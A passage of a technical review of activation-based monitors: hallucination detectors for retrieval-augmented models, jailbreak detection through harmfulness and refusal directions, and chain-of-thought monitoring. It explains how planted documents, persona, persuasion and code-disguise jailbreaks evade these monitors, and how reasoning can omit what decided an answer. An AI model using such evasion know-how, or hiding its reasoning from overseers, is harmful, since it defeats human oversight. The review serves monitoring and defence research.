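ReDeEP detects answers that depart from the retrieved documents by measuring how much the model draws on those documents and how much its feed-forward layers add from knowledge learned in training. To measure the feed-forward contribution, it decodes the model's internal state into a probability distribution over the vocabulary before a feed-forward layer (p) and after it (q), then calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two: P = ½ · Σ p(i) log( p(i) / m(i) ) + ½ · Σ q(i) log( q(i) / m(i) ), with m = (p + q) / 2. A higher P means the layer changed the distribution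 more. An answer is more likely to be unsupported by the documents when P is high and the model draws little on the retrieved text.

P is zero if the block leaves the prediction unchanged. The hallucination score combines the later feed-forward blocks with the copying heads,

H = α · Σ P − β · Σ E,

where a regression on labelled answers supplies the positive weights α and β. The score for a whole answer is the average of H over its tokens. A faster version splits the document and the answer into chunks, and uses a separate text encoder to compare each answer chunk with the document chunk that receives the most attention.

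The following example uses invented numbers, with one head, one feed-forward block, α = 5, β = 1 and an alarm threshold of −0.4. In the document, the allowance is 60 euros, and the model's only candidate answers are "60" and "50".

| What happens | Probability of "60" before and after the block | P | E | H | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored knowledge overrides the document, and the model answers "50" | 70%, 30% | 0.082 | 0.40 | 0.01 | Yes |
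| Stored knowledge adds little, and the model answers "60" | 70%, 80% | 0.007 | 0.70 | −0.67 | No |
| Stored knowledge supports the document, and the model answers "60" | 30%, 70% | 0.082 | 0.70 | −0.29 | Yes |

The false alarm on the supported answer occurs because P measures the size of the change but not its direction, so a block that pushes the model toward the document's answer scores as high as one that pushes it away. ReDeEP estimates how strongly the model used each route, not whether the routes favoured different answers, so it is not strictly a disagreement score.

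### How well it detects hallucinations

Sun and colleagues compared ReDeEP with 16 other detectors on RAGTruth and on Dolly, a second collection of tasks with accurate documents. The table gives the AUROC of ReDeEP's chunk version and of the best competing detector in each test.

| Model | RAGTruth, ReDeEP | RAGTruth, best competitor | Dolly, ReDeEP | Dolly, best competitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
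| Llama-2-7B | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

The lead on RAGTruth is small, and the paper gives no false alarm rate. One can estimate it for Llama-2-7B, where ReDeEP detected 81% of the hallucinated answers and the reported scores imply that about 65% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. If the test set had 450 answers, 226 of them hallucinated, which fits these figures, then ReDeEP also flagged about 100 of the 224 faithful answers, a false alarm rate of roughly 45%.

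ReDeEP did much worse on longer documents. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested it on TRIVIA+, their own benchmark, whose documents average 9,300 characters. Its AUROC was 0.59 with activations from Llama-2-7B and 0.60 with Llama-2-13B. With the 13B model, 37% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations, barely more than the 35% it would get by flagging every answer, and its false alarm rate works out at close to 90%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked to compare each answer with its document, detected 82% of the hallucinations, with a false alarm rate of about 29%.

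Part of the decline has a practical cause. ReDeEP needs the full table of attention weights, which grows with the square of the text's length. For 14% to 22% of the answers, the table did not fit on a graphics card with 95 GB of memory, so Chen and colleagues gave those answers a neutral score. In addition, ReDeEP used activations from Llama models, but no Llama model had written any of the answers.

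### Reading one model's answer with another

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) used that arrangement deliberately. They used Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough to run almost anywhere, to compute the same kinds of score for answers from GPT-4.1 mini, whose activations are not public. The questions were about large American companies' financial reports. Other AI models labelled the hallucinations, so the results measure agreement with those models rather than with human annotators.

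Each sentence of an answer had 476 scores, taken from all heads and layers. Tan and colleagues removed the redundant scores, trained a classifier on Qwen's own answers, and flagged an answer if the classifier flagged any of its sentences. They used all the heads because they did not find in Qwen the link between copying heads and hallucination that Sun and colleagues had found in Llama.

| | Detection rate, Qwen's answers | Alarms that are real, Qwen's answers | Detection rate, GPT-4.1 mini's answers | Alarms that are real, GPT-4.1 mini's answers |
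| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier on Qwen's activations | 90% | 64% | 94% | 63% |
| Asking Qwen3-0.6B | 20% | 70% | 31% | 79% |
| Asking GPT-5 | 93% | 77% | 66% | 92% |

The small model's activations were far more useful than its written verdict. On GPT-4.1 mini's answers, the classifier detected more hallucinations than GPT-5 did, but more than a third of its alarms were false, compared with 8% for GPT-5. It was also slow, taking 42 seconds per answer on a single graphics card.

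Whether this still counts as internal disagreement depends on which model's activations are scored. If a model rereads its own answer with the same prompt, it computes the same activations as when it wrote the answer, so the scores describe the process that produced the text. When Qwen reads an answer by GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen's feed-forward blocks draw on Qwen's stored knowledge. If GPT-4.1 mini recalled the old allowance of 50 euros and Qwen never learned it, Qwen's activations can show only that "50" fits the document badly, not that GPT-4.1 mini recalled it.

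Tan and colleagues justify the method by assuming that a grounded answer relies more on the document than on stored knowledge, whichever model processes it. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, treat hallucination as a mismatch between the answer and its source. On that view, which seems the better description, the second model is an outside check on the text, even though the monitor reads that model's activations. Such a check may still be useful, and may share fewer errors with the model that wrote the answer, but a high score is not evidence of a conflict inside the model that wrote the answer.

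Much of the signal doesn't seem to depend on which model wrote the answer. In the RAGTruth tests by Chen and colleagues, ReDeEP's AUROC with Llama-2-7B was 0.747 on that model's own answers and 0.737 on answers from six models. With Llama-2-13B, the AUROC fell further, from 0.798 to 0.727, so some of the larger model's signal may be specific to its own answers. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of answers may also differ in difficulty.

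Singh and colleagues read RAGTruth answers with seven models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and reached an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84, above ReDeEP's published results for Llama-2-7B. However, they trained their classifiers on more than 10,000 RAGTruth examples and included a separate hallucination detector's verdict as an input. On a collection outside the training data, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.77, and six to nine of the signals reversed direction, depending on the reading model. Strong feed-forward activity, for instance, was associated with hallucination in the training data but with faithful answers in the new collection, which had longer documents.

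### When stored knowledge helps

A similar reversal appears in work on citations. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) had two Llama models write long reports from up to 15 documents and cite a source for each claim. They examined the models' activations at the digit that identifies the source. In one example, a report correctly gives the standard adult dose of a drug as 100 mg but cites a document that says 10 mg, so a reader who checks the source will find a contradiction.

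ReDeEP's two scores predicted false citations with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model and the classifier. Feed-forward activity was stronger for correct citations than for false ones, contrary to ReDeEP's account. Dassen and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge can support what the model reads, as it does for "60" in the invented example. Their result doesn't refute ReDeEP's earlier finding, because they measured the length of the vector a block adds rather than the change in the prediction, and only at citation digits.

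The researchers also introduced a score that comes closer to measuring disagreement between the routes. It is the cosine similarity between what attention and the feed-forward block add at the same layer. A value near −1 means the block largely cancels what attention added. In the 3-billion-parameter model, correct citations had a higher similarity than false ones. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which kind scored higher depended on the classifier and heads used, so the result is hard to interpret. The full detector reached an AUROC of 0.74 on the larger model, where it caught 69% of the false citations and flagged about a third of the correct ones.

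*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower false alarm rate with a method that estimates how much each part of an answer depends on the document and how much on earlier parts of the answer. A small trained language model then classifies each part using that part and its main sources. On RAGTruth answers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector flagged 14% of the correct answers, and 22% of the answers it passed were hallucinated. At a looser setting, it flagged no correct answers, but 27% of the answers it passed were hallucinated.

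### Do knowledge conflicts and hallucinations go together?

ReDeEP attributes hallucinations to stored knowledge that outweighs the document. Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2026), in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested the related idea that knowledge conflicts and hallucinations leave similar patterns in the activations. They trained a probe to detect one and tested whether it also detected the other, rather than counting how often the two occur together.

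The conflict probe was trained on NQ-Swap, which has 4,746 questions, each with one passage that supports the model's stored answer and one that contradicts it. In LLaMA-3-8B, the probe distinguished the two kinds of passage with about 80% accuracy at layer 13. When Laraspata and colleagues applied the same probe as the model processed questions and answers from three hallucination datasets, its AUROC stayed close to 0.5. Accuracy reached about 0.65 at a few early and late layers but fell between layers 15 and 25, where the probe had detected conflicts well.

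Laraspata and colleagues also tested whether hallucination probes can detect knowledge conflicts. They trained the probes on Falcon-7B's answers to trivia questions and tested them on NQ-Swap. The probe on the output logits had an AUROC of 0.655 for hallucinations but 0.517 for conflicts. Probes on the activations did no better than about 0.55. The researchers conclude that the two phenomena are not strongly aligned, and that a knowledge conflict alone is not enough to predict a hallucination.

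That conclusion is plausible even without the experiment, because conflict and hallucination can each occur without the other. A model can follow the new travel rules in a document despite remembering the old ones, which is a conflict but not a hallucination. It can also hallucinate an allowance when neither the document nor its training data contains one, so there is nothing for the two to conflict over. *RAGognizer* (2026), which trains a detector together with the generator, reports an AUROC of only 0.69 when the model has no document.

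However, the experiment is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. A probe can fail on a new dataset just because the prompts look different. The hallucination datasets also contained answers written by other models, so LLaMA-3-8B was reading false statements rather than producing them. Each direction was tested on only one model. Finally, the study covered factual errors in general, so it doesn't show whether conflicts explain departures from a retrieved document.

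### When the document is wrong

Sun and colleagues limited their study to documents that are accurate and relevant. Real collections also contain outdated pages, and sometimes pages that an attacker has planted. Suppose a user asks how many members the European Union has, and the system retrieves a page from 2018 that says 28. The United Kingdom left in 2020, so the right answer is 27. A model that answers "27" departs from the document and may trigger an alarm, while an answer of "28" leaves the monitor no departure to detect.

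If an attacker edits a medical page to list a maximum drug dose that is ten times too high, an answer that matches the page is dangerous.

| Document | The answer follows it | The answer departs from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Correct answer, no alarm | Usually a wrong answer, alarm |
| Outdated or planted | Wrong answer, no alarm | Correct answer if the stored knowledge is right, alarm |

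Even a perfect detector of departures would have this problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model answers 1,000 questions and departs from 10% of correct documents and 40% of false ones. Assume every departure from a correct document is an error and every departure from a false one is right. If 50 of the 1,000 documents are false, the detector raises 115 alarms, of which 95 (83%) flag wrong answers, and it misses 30 wrong answers that follow a false document. If 300 are false, only 70 of its 190 alarms (37%) flag wrong answers, and it misses 180.

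Benchmarks for this task usually hide the problem because they measure faithfulness to the document, not truth. The annotation rules for TRIVIA+ count a clearly false answer as supported if the article supports it. They also count some true answers as unsupported, such as one that correctly identifies Pete Docter as Pixar's chief creative officer when the article mentions only "Docter" and not his job. These rules suit a summary of a contract or a witness statement, which should report the document's claims even if they are false. They are less suitable for a medical question because the user needs the truth.

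The ambiguity matters more if the system acts on the alarm automatically. Sun and colleagues built a correction that strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward blocks whenever a token's score passes the threshold. It reduced hallucinations in their tests, where the documents were accurate, but if an attacker had planted a document containing a false claim, the same correction would push the model toward that claim.

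### Telling a fault from a justified departure

Running the model again without the document can help explain the departure. If it answers 27 with high confidence both times, stored knowledge probably caused the departure. If its confidence is low without the document, an unsupported answer is more likely to be invented. This check requires an extra run of the model, but it compares two explicit answers, which ReDeEP's scores don't do.

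The monitor must also check whether the document addresses the question, because ignoring an irrelevant document is not an error. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines three signals: how well the document matches the question's topic, how factually consistent the two are, and whether the model could answer unaided. The first two come from separate text encoders trained on paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated statements. The topic encoder learns to place a contradiction near the original statement, while the factual encoder learns to separate them.

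On a set of conflicts built from the public database Wikidata, the method had an AUROC of 0.90. Compared with prompting alone, giving the model the signals as extra input reduced the share of cases in which a misleading document overrode it by 29 percentage points. One weakness is that the factual score compares the document with the question, and a question such as "How many members does the EU have?" contains no claim for a document to contradict.

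None of these signals shows which source is right. Suppose the retrieved page is current and gives the figure as 27, but the model confidently answers 28 from old training data. The topical match, the contradiction and the model's confidence could all be the same as before, even though the document is now correct. The page's date would distinguish the two cases, but a planted page can carry a recent date. Detecting a planted page therefore requires a trusted publisher, a record of who edited the page, or a second source that did not copy from the first.

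Such checks will make mistakes too, and Ye and colleagues derive what those mistakes cost. Let r be the share of bad documents, m the share of them that the detector misses, and f its false alarm rate on good ones. Let e be the model's error rate with a good document and no alarm, w its error rate after an alarm, and u its error rate after a missed bad document. The detector then leaves the overall error rate above e by

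(1 − r) · f · (w − e) + r · [ (1 − m) · w + m · u − e ].

Suppose that 10% of retrieved documents are bad and a detector misses 20% of them. Suppose also that, without a warning, the model answers wrongly 5% of the time when the document is good and 80% of the time when it is bad, and that after a warning it answers wrongly 15% of the time in either case. Without a detector, 12.5% of its answers are wrong. A detector that flags 5% of good documents reduces that to 7.8%, but one that flags 45% of them reduces it only to 11.4%, because each false alarm raises the chance of a wrong answer from 5% to 15%.

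## When a model recognises a harmful request but does not refuse it

Two channels can also conflict over what a model should do. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with crimes or violence by showing them harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding refusals over helpful answers to such requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an answer despite this training. Some jailbreaks add a string of characters that a search program found. Others surround the request with a persuasive argument, give the model a persona to play, or disguise the request as a programming task.

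When a model answers a request that its activations still represent as harmful, the conflict could reveal a jailbreak. But if the jailbreak hides the harm from the model, the activations and the reply are both consistent with a harmless request, so a monitor has no conflict to detect.

### A harmfulness direction and a refusal direction

Researchers often look for such a judgement as a direction in the activations. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, describe the usual method. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, average each group's activations at one layer and one token, and take the difference:

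v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues used this method to find a refusal direction. Removing it from the activations stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. But models refuse most of the harmful requests in the data used to find this direction and answer most of the harmless ones, so the direction could represent harm, refusal or both.

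In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used two kinds of exception, harmful requests the model answered and harmless ones it refused, to tell harmfulness and refusal apart in the model's activations. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply, with a few fixed tokens in between that mark the end of the user's turn. At each position, they separately averaged the activations for harmful requests the model refused and for harmless requests it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for the exceptions.

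At the end of the request, the exceptions grouped by whether the request was harmful, but just before the reply they grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues therefore took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. However, Chua and colleagues found that the separation depended on depth in Llama-3.1-8B, where the directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and separated mainly after layer 20.

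The choice of positions rests partly on an observation by Zhao and colleagues that models refuse much less often without the tokens that follow the request, which suggested that refusal forms there. This evidence is weaker than it looked, because when Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar repeated the test on 18 models, the replies mostly became incoherent and the models did not comply more often (*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, 2026).

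### What steering shows

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations of a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". The model answered "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it. For a request to make a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

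This is good evidence about the harmfulness direction, which produces refusals in ordinary use but an affirmative word here, so it does more than make words of refusal more likely. The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker because "No" is a word of refusal. Adding that direction to the bomb request also changed the answer to "No", so the unchanged answer for the cake doesn't show that the model's judgement stayed the same. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers suggested that the refusal direction mostly triggers words of refusal directly.

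Jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some of them. The harmfulness signal also changed little when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It compares the activations at the end of a request with the two averages at every layer:

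s(x) = (1/(L + 1)) · Σ [ cos(hₗ, μₗ⁺) − cos(hₗ, μₗ⁻) ],

where hₗ is the activation vector at layer l, μₗ⁺ is the average for harmful requests, and μₗ⁻ is the average for harmless ones. The sum covers the L layers and the initial embedding. Latent Guard flags a request if s is zero or higher. It reads the harm signal alone and doesn't check whether the model refuses.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate safety classifier from Meta. They tested both on jailbreaks that use added strings, persuasion or prompt templates, and on harmful requests the model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. They report that Latent Guard was comparable to or better than Llama Guard across the types of jailbreak. Its advantage was clearest on persuasion and on wrongly refused harmless requests. With Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the persuasion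 prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard.

Mishra and colleagues got a different result on 15 open models. They used 1,712 harmful requests disguised with slang, misspellings, persuasion or jailbreak wrappers, and 536 harmless requests that contained alarming words or jailbreak wrappers. Latent Guard had a median AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.81 for Llama Guard, and Llama Guard did better with every model. Even a classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.75, though it was trained on more examples.

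Llama Guard also ranked the persuasion prompts better, and its threshold probably explains the apparent conflict with the 17.8%. Persuasion lowered its AUROC by at most 0.03, but Llama Guard flagged only 11% of the persuasive versions of requests that it flagged in plain form. An operator could catch many of the missed requests by lowering the threshold, but this would also cause more false alarms.

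### Comparing the harm signal with the reply

A monitor that also checks whether the model refused can distinguish four cases:

| Harm signal | Reply | Likely meaning | Another possible explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Refusal | The model correctly refused a harmful request | A harmless request misled both channels |
| High | Answer | A jailbreak succeeded, or the model failed to refuse a plain harmful request | The request only sounds harmful, or the reply is safe |
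| Low | Refusal | The model refused a harmless request | The harm signal missed a harmful request |
| Low | Answer | The model answered a harmless request | An attack suppressed both signals |

Latent Guard alone gives the same alarm whether the model refuses or answers. Comparing the harm signal with the model's response identifies harmful requests that still need attention because the model answered them, as well as refusals that were probably unnecessary. The comparison cannot find a harmful request that the harm signal misses and the model answers.

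Suppose 200 of 10,000 requests are harmful. The model refuses 150 of them, along with 100 harmless requests. The harm detector flags 145 of the refused harmful requests and 20 of the 50 that the model answered. It also flags 30 of the refused harmless requests and 270 of the other 9,700. Used alone, the detector flags 465 requests, of which 165 (35%) are harmful, but the model has already refused 145 of those. Comparing the detector's output with the model's decision picks out two kinds of disagreement. The model answered 290 of the flagged requests, and only 20 of these (7%) are harmful. It refused 75 requests that the detector didn't flag, and 70 of these (93%) are harmless. With these invented numbers, the comparison is much better at finding the model's unnecessary refusals than the harmful requests that it answered.

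The monitor also has to recognise a refusal. Researchers commonly do this by searching the reply for stock phrases such as an apology. Mishra and colleagues used another language model to check 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, and it classified only 13 as giving harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. A monitor that uses phrase matching would report many conflicts where the model had behaved safely.

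### How independent the harm signal is

A disagreement monitor needs a harm signal that doesn't merely copy the decision to refuse. To test this, Mishra and colleagues compared models in pairs, using only the prompts that exactly one of the two refused. For models A and B, they calculated

Π = π_A + π_B − 1,

where π_A is the AUROC with which A's harm score separates the prompts A refused from those it answered, and π_B is the same for B. If the two models gave every prompt the same score, an AUROC of 0.7 for A would mean 0.3 for B, and Π would be zero. If each score followed its own model's decisions with an AUROC of 0.7, Π would be 0.4.

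Latent Guard's score had a Π of 0.04 when read at the end of the request and 0.23 when read just before the reply. The model's own probability of starting with a refusal had a Π of 0.45. The signal at the end of the request is therefore almost independent of each model's decision, which supports the main finding of Zhao and colleagues.

Latent Guard is also less accurate than the models' own refusals. Mishra and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%. The refusals caught a median of 32% of the harmful prompts, while Latent Guard caught 23%. The same score caught 44% when it was read just before the reply, but by then it depended on the model's decision whether to refuse, which the monitor is supposed to check. They tested 38 ways of reading the activations, and every one that clearly beat the refusals depended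 on that decision in the same way.

The test is somewhat unfair to a disagreement monitor because it penalises the monitor for missing harmful prompts that the model refuses anyway. The monitor only needs to catch the harmful prompts that the model answers. The score, read just before the reply, caught 18% of those, about the same as Llama Guard's 19%.

The choice of harmless prompts can also make jailbreaks seem easy to detect. With its threshold set to flag about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, a trained probe flagged 72% of the persuasion prompts and 79% of the harmful prompts in jailbreak wrappers that the models had answered. But at that threshold it also flagged 35% of the disguised harmless prompts, and Latent Guard flagged 30%.

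### Present in the activations but not acted on

Liu, He and colleagues argue in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026) that many jailbreaks exploit a gap between recognising harm and enforcing a refusal. They trained a probe at every layer of seven models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, then tracked how disguising harmful requests changed the probes' classifications. In Qwen3-4B, when a harmful request followed a fictional introduction, the early layers' probes usually detected it, but the final layers' probes mostly missed it. They interpret this as later layers overriding a safety signal.

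The probes detect information about harm, but this does not show that the model has judged the request harmful. Liu and colleagues trained them on 1,000 descriptions based on explicit images and 1,000 harmless scenes at home. The probes could already separate the two groups accurately after the first layer, where much of the signal may come from vocabulary.

Layer-by-layer tests by Mishra and colleagues support part of their account. The harm score, measured just before the reply, was nearly independent of the refusal decision in the first 40% of the layers and followed it increasingly closely in later layers. But no layer gave a score that was both independent of the decision and better at detecting harm than the refusals were.

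Liu and colleagues combined several layers into a detector called Sentinel. With Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 90.5% accuracy on four collections of prompts, compared with 64.7% when they asked the model itself to judge them. On the most varied collection, however, the model's own judgments ranked the prompts better than Sentinel did, with an AUROC of 0.855 against 0.751. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, which describes a detector with one direction per layer, reports an F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) of 98.4 on jailbreaks, compared with 96.9 for the best guard model. High scores on familiar kinds of prompt are weak evidence, because even Mishra and colleagues' word-frequency classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on those.

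### Attacks that remove the disagreement

Some attacks leave no harm signal to compare with the reply. Chua and colleagues examined successful jailbreaks of three kinds in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, just before the model began its reply:

| Kind of attack | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Playing a persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | Suppressed | Active |
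| Disguise as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

A monitor that compares the harm signal with the reply can detect only the persona attack. Comparing the two directions would also reveal a conflict in the rewritten requests, but that conflict would look like an unnecessary refusal even though the model answers. Requests disguised as code look nearly the same as harmless ones on both measures.

The harm signal often returned once the model began to answer. Chua and colleagues measured new harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of replies. Both became strongly active for persona attacks and rewritten requests, but only moderately active for code. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harm in what it writes but doesn't stop. A simpler explanation may be that the directions are detecting the harmful text now in the reply, which any text classifier could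 do.

### Training the two directions together

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is the remedy Chua and colleagues propose. It trains a small set of added weights so that harmful requests activate both directions. For a harmful request, the training penalty is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities between the activations and the two directions, and m is the target value. If m is 0.5 and a persona attack gives 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal, the penalty is 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal. For a harmless request, the penalty is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), so training pushes both signals down.

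The same penalties apply to the activations during the reply. A third term trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests, and a fourth keeps its predictions on harmless requests close to those of the original model. Training changes the activations, so HARC remeasures the directions every 200 steps.

The table shows the results for two models. The attack figures give the share of attacks that succeeded. XSTest and CoCoNot contain harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The capability score is the average of five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming, following instructions and conversation.

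| | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen-2.5-7B, before | Qwen-2.5-7B, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated rewriting | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| Disguise as code | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Refusals on XSTest | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Refusals on CoCoNot | 7.4% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
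| Capability score | 66.8 | 67.0 | 71.4 | 71.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reduced average attack success to 15.7% for Llama and 25.7% for Qwen, compared with 9.2% and 13.3% for HARC. Ordinary fine-tuning also made the models refuse 24% to 41% of the harmless test requests. The penalties on the directions therefore seem to help the models refuse more selectively.

HARC helped least against requests disguised as code, because these activate neither direction enough for the training to strengthen it. If the four attacks were equally common, code would account for 78% of the remaining successes on Llama and 64% on Qwen. A disagreement monitor would add little against these requests, because they suppress the harm signal as well as the refusal signal. Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against prompts designed to defeat it. They found that someone with access to the weights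 could undo it by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples.

### Requests that only look harmful

A doctor may ask which dose of a drug is fatal, a lawyer may ask how a client's fraud worked, and a novelist may ask how a character could poison a rival. These requests share topics and vocabulary with harmful ones, so the harm signal may be high even when the model is right to answer. Mishra and colleagues cite work by Schwarz (2026) in which the AUROC of probes fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 when harmful and harmless requests were about the same topic.

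A single word can cause an error, as in a harmless request for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it but Latent Guard flagged it, so a disagreement monitor would have raised a false alarm. With Gemma-3-12B, which refused the request, Latent Guard did not flag it, and the monitor would have correctly identified an unnecessary refusal.

Latent Guard is less accurate on requests in jailbreak-style wrappers, which often involve role-play or invented scenarios. Mishra and colleagues tested it on harmful and harmless requests in similar wrappers, at its original threshold. With Gemma-3-12B, it missed 11% of the harmful requests and flagged 79% of the harmless ones. With Qwen3-32B, it missed 80% and flagged 3%. For every model, the two error rates added up to between 0.78 and 0.96, close to the 1.0 expected from random guessing. Llama Guard's total was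 0.50.

Training a probe on more harmless requests that sound alarming reduces false alarms on those requests but can increase them on other harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues trained a linear probe on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless requests, many of the harmless ones chosen because they sound alarming. With a threshold set on harmless prompts containing alarming words, the probe caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the models refused. But at that threshold it also flagged 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, while the models refused 4%.

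A request may not contain enough information to show whether it is harmful. One harmful prompt in the tests was framed as fraud prevention. Neither Latent Guard nor Llama Guard flagged it, and Gemma-3-12B responded by explaining how people fabricate invoices. A real auditor could send the same prompt, so a monitor would need other evidence, such as the user's verified role or earlier requests, to distinguish an auditor from someone planning fraud.

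## When written reasoning lags behind the answer or leaves out what decided it

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a second model can read it to check how the answer came about, but the text is only one channel of information about the model. It can lag behind the activations, which may already point to option B while the model is still writing about all four options. It can also leave out what decided the answer, such as a remark in the prompt that a professor favours B. Neither requires a hidden aim, since developers mostly train reasoning models to reach right answers, not to report promptly how they reached them.

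### Three early readings of the answer

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured the lag in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. Their questions had four options each. Those from MMLU-Redux cover 57 subjects and mainly test recall, while those from GPQA-Diamond are graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. The researchers cut each reasoning text at many points and used the part before the cut to predict which option the model would finally choose, right or wrong. They did this in three ways:

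- An attention probe read the activations.
- Forced answering ended the reasoning at the cut, made the model answer at once, and turned the logits of the four letters into probabilities.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial reasoning and named the option the model seemed to have settled on, or none.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, and the text monitor caught up only later. On GPQA, all three started with low accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the text continues as if the question were still open, even though the answer can already be read from the activations. One MMLU question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options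 three times.

A linear probe failed at this task. At its best layer it predicted the final answer 31.85% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 87.98% for the attention probe. The linear probe reads one token's vector, so it works only if the answer is present at whichever token happens to come last before the cut. An attention probe reads all the tokens so far and learns which ones to rely on. In its basic form, the score for one option is

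s = Σ αⱼ · (w · xⱼ), with αⱼ = exp(q · xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · xₖ),

where xⱼ is the activation vector at token j, w picks out the evidence for that option, and q picks out the tokens worth reading. If only five tokens in 500 carry the answer, a probe on a single token will usually miss them, while an attention probe can give those five nearly all the weight.

A more flexible probe might work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. The researchers tested for this by training an attention probe on random labels, and its accuracy fell to 28%. That control is weak, because random labels contain nothing that could carry over to new questions. Forced answering is better evidence, since it needs no probe and showed the same early accuracy on MMLU.

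### The performativity rate

To put a number on the lag, Boppana and colleagues divided each reasoning text into twentieths and fitted a smooth curve to the accuracy of each method. The performativity rate is the difference between the slopes of two curves, averaged over the text:

rate = average of | Δprobe − Δmonitor |.

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises in a straight line from 0.85 to 0.95 over the whole text, and the monitor's rises from 0.35 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.60, so the rate, which is the difference between them, is 0.50. A rate near zero means that each additional stretch of text raises both accuracies by about the same amount.

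| | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between easy and hard questions was large for DeepSeek-R1 and smaller for GPT-OSS. The answer to an MMLU question also became readable later in smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 than in DeepSeek-R1 itself, presumably because the smaller models had to work out what the large one could recall.

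The rate is zero whenever the two curves rise in parallel, however far apart they are. It describes a set of questions, so a monitor can't compute it for a single response. It also depends on the text monitor's instruction not to solve the question itself. Without that instruction, the monitor could probably have predicted most of DeepSeek-R1's answers to easy questions without reading any reasoning. The gap therefore measures what the text has disclosed so far, not what an outside observer could have worked out.

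### Backtracking and real uncertainty

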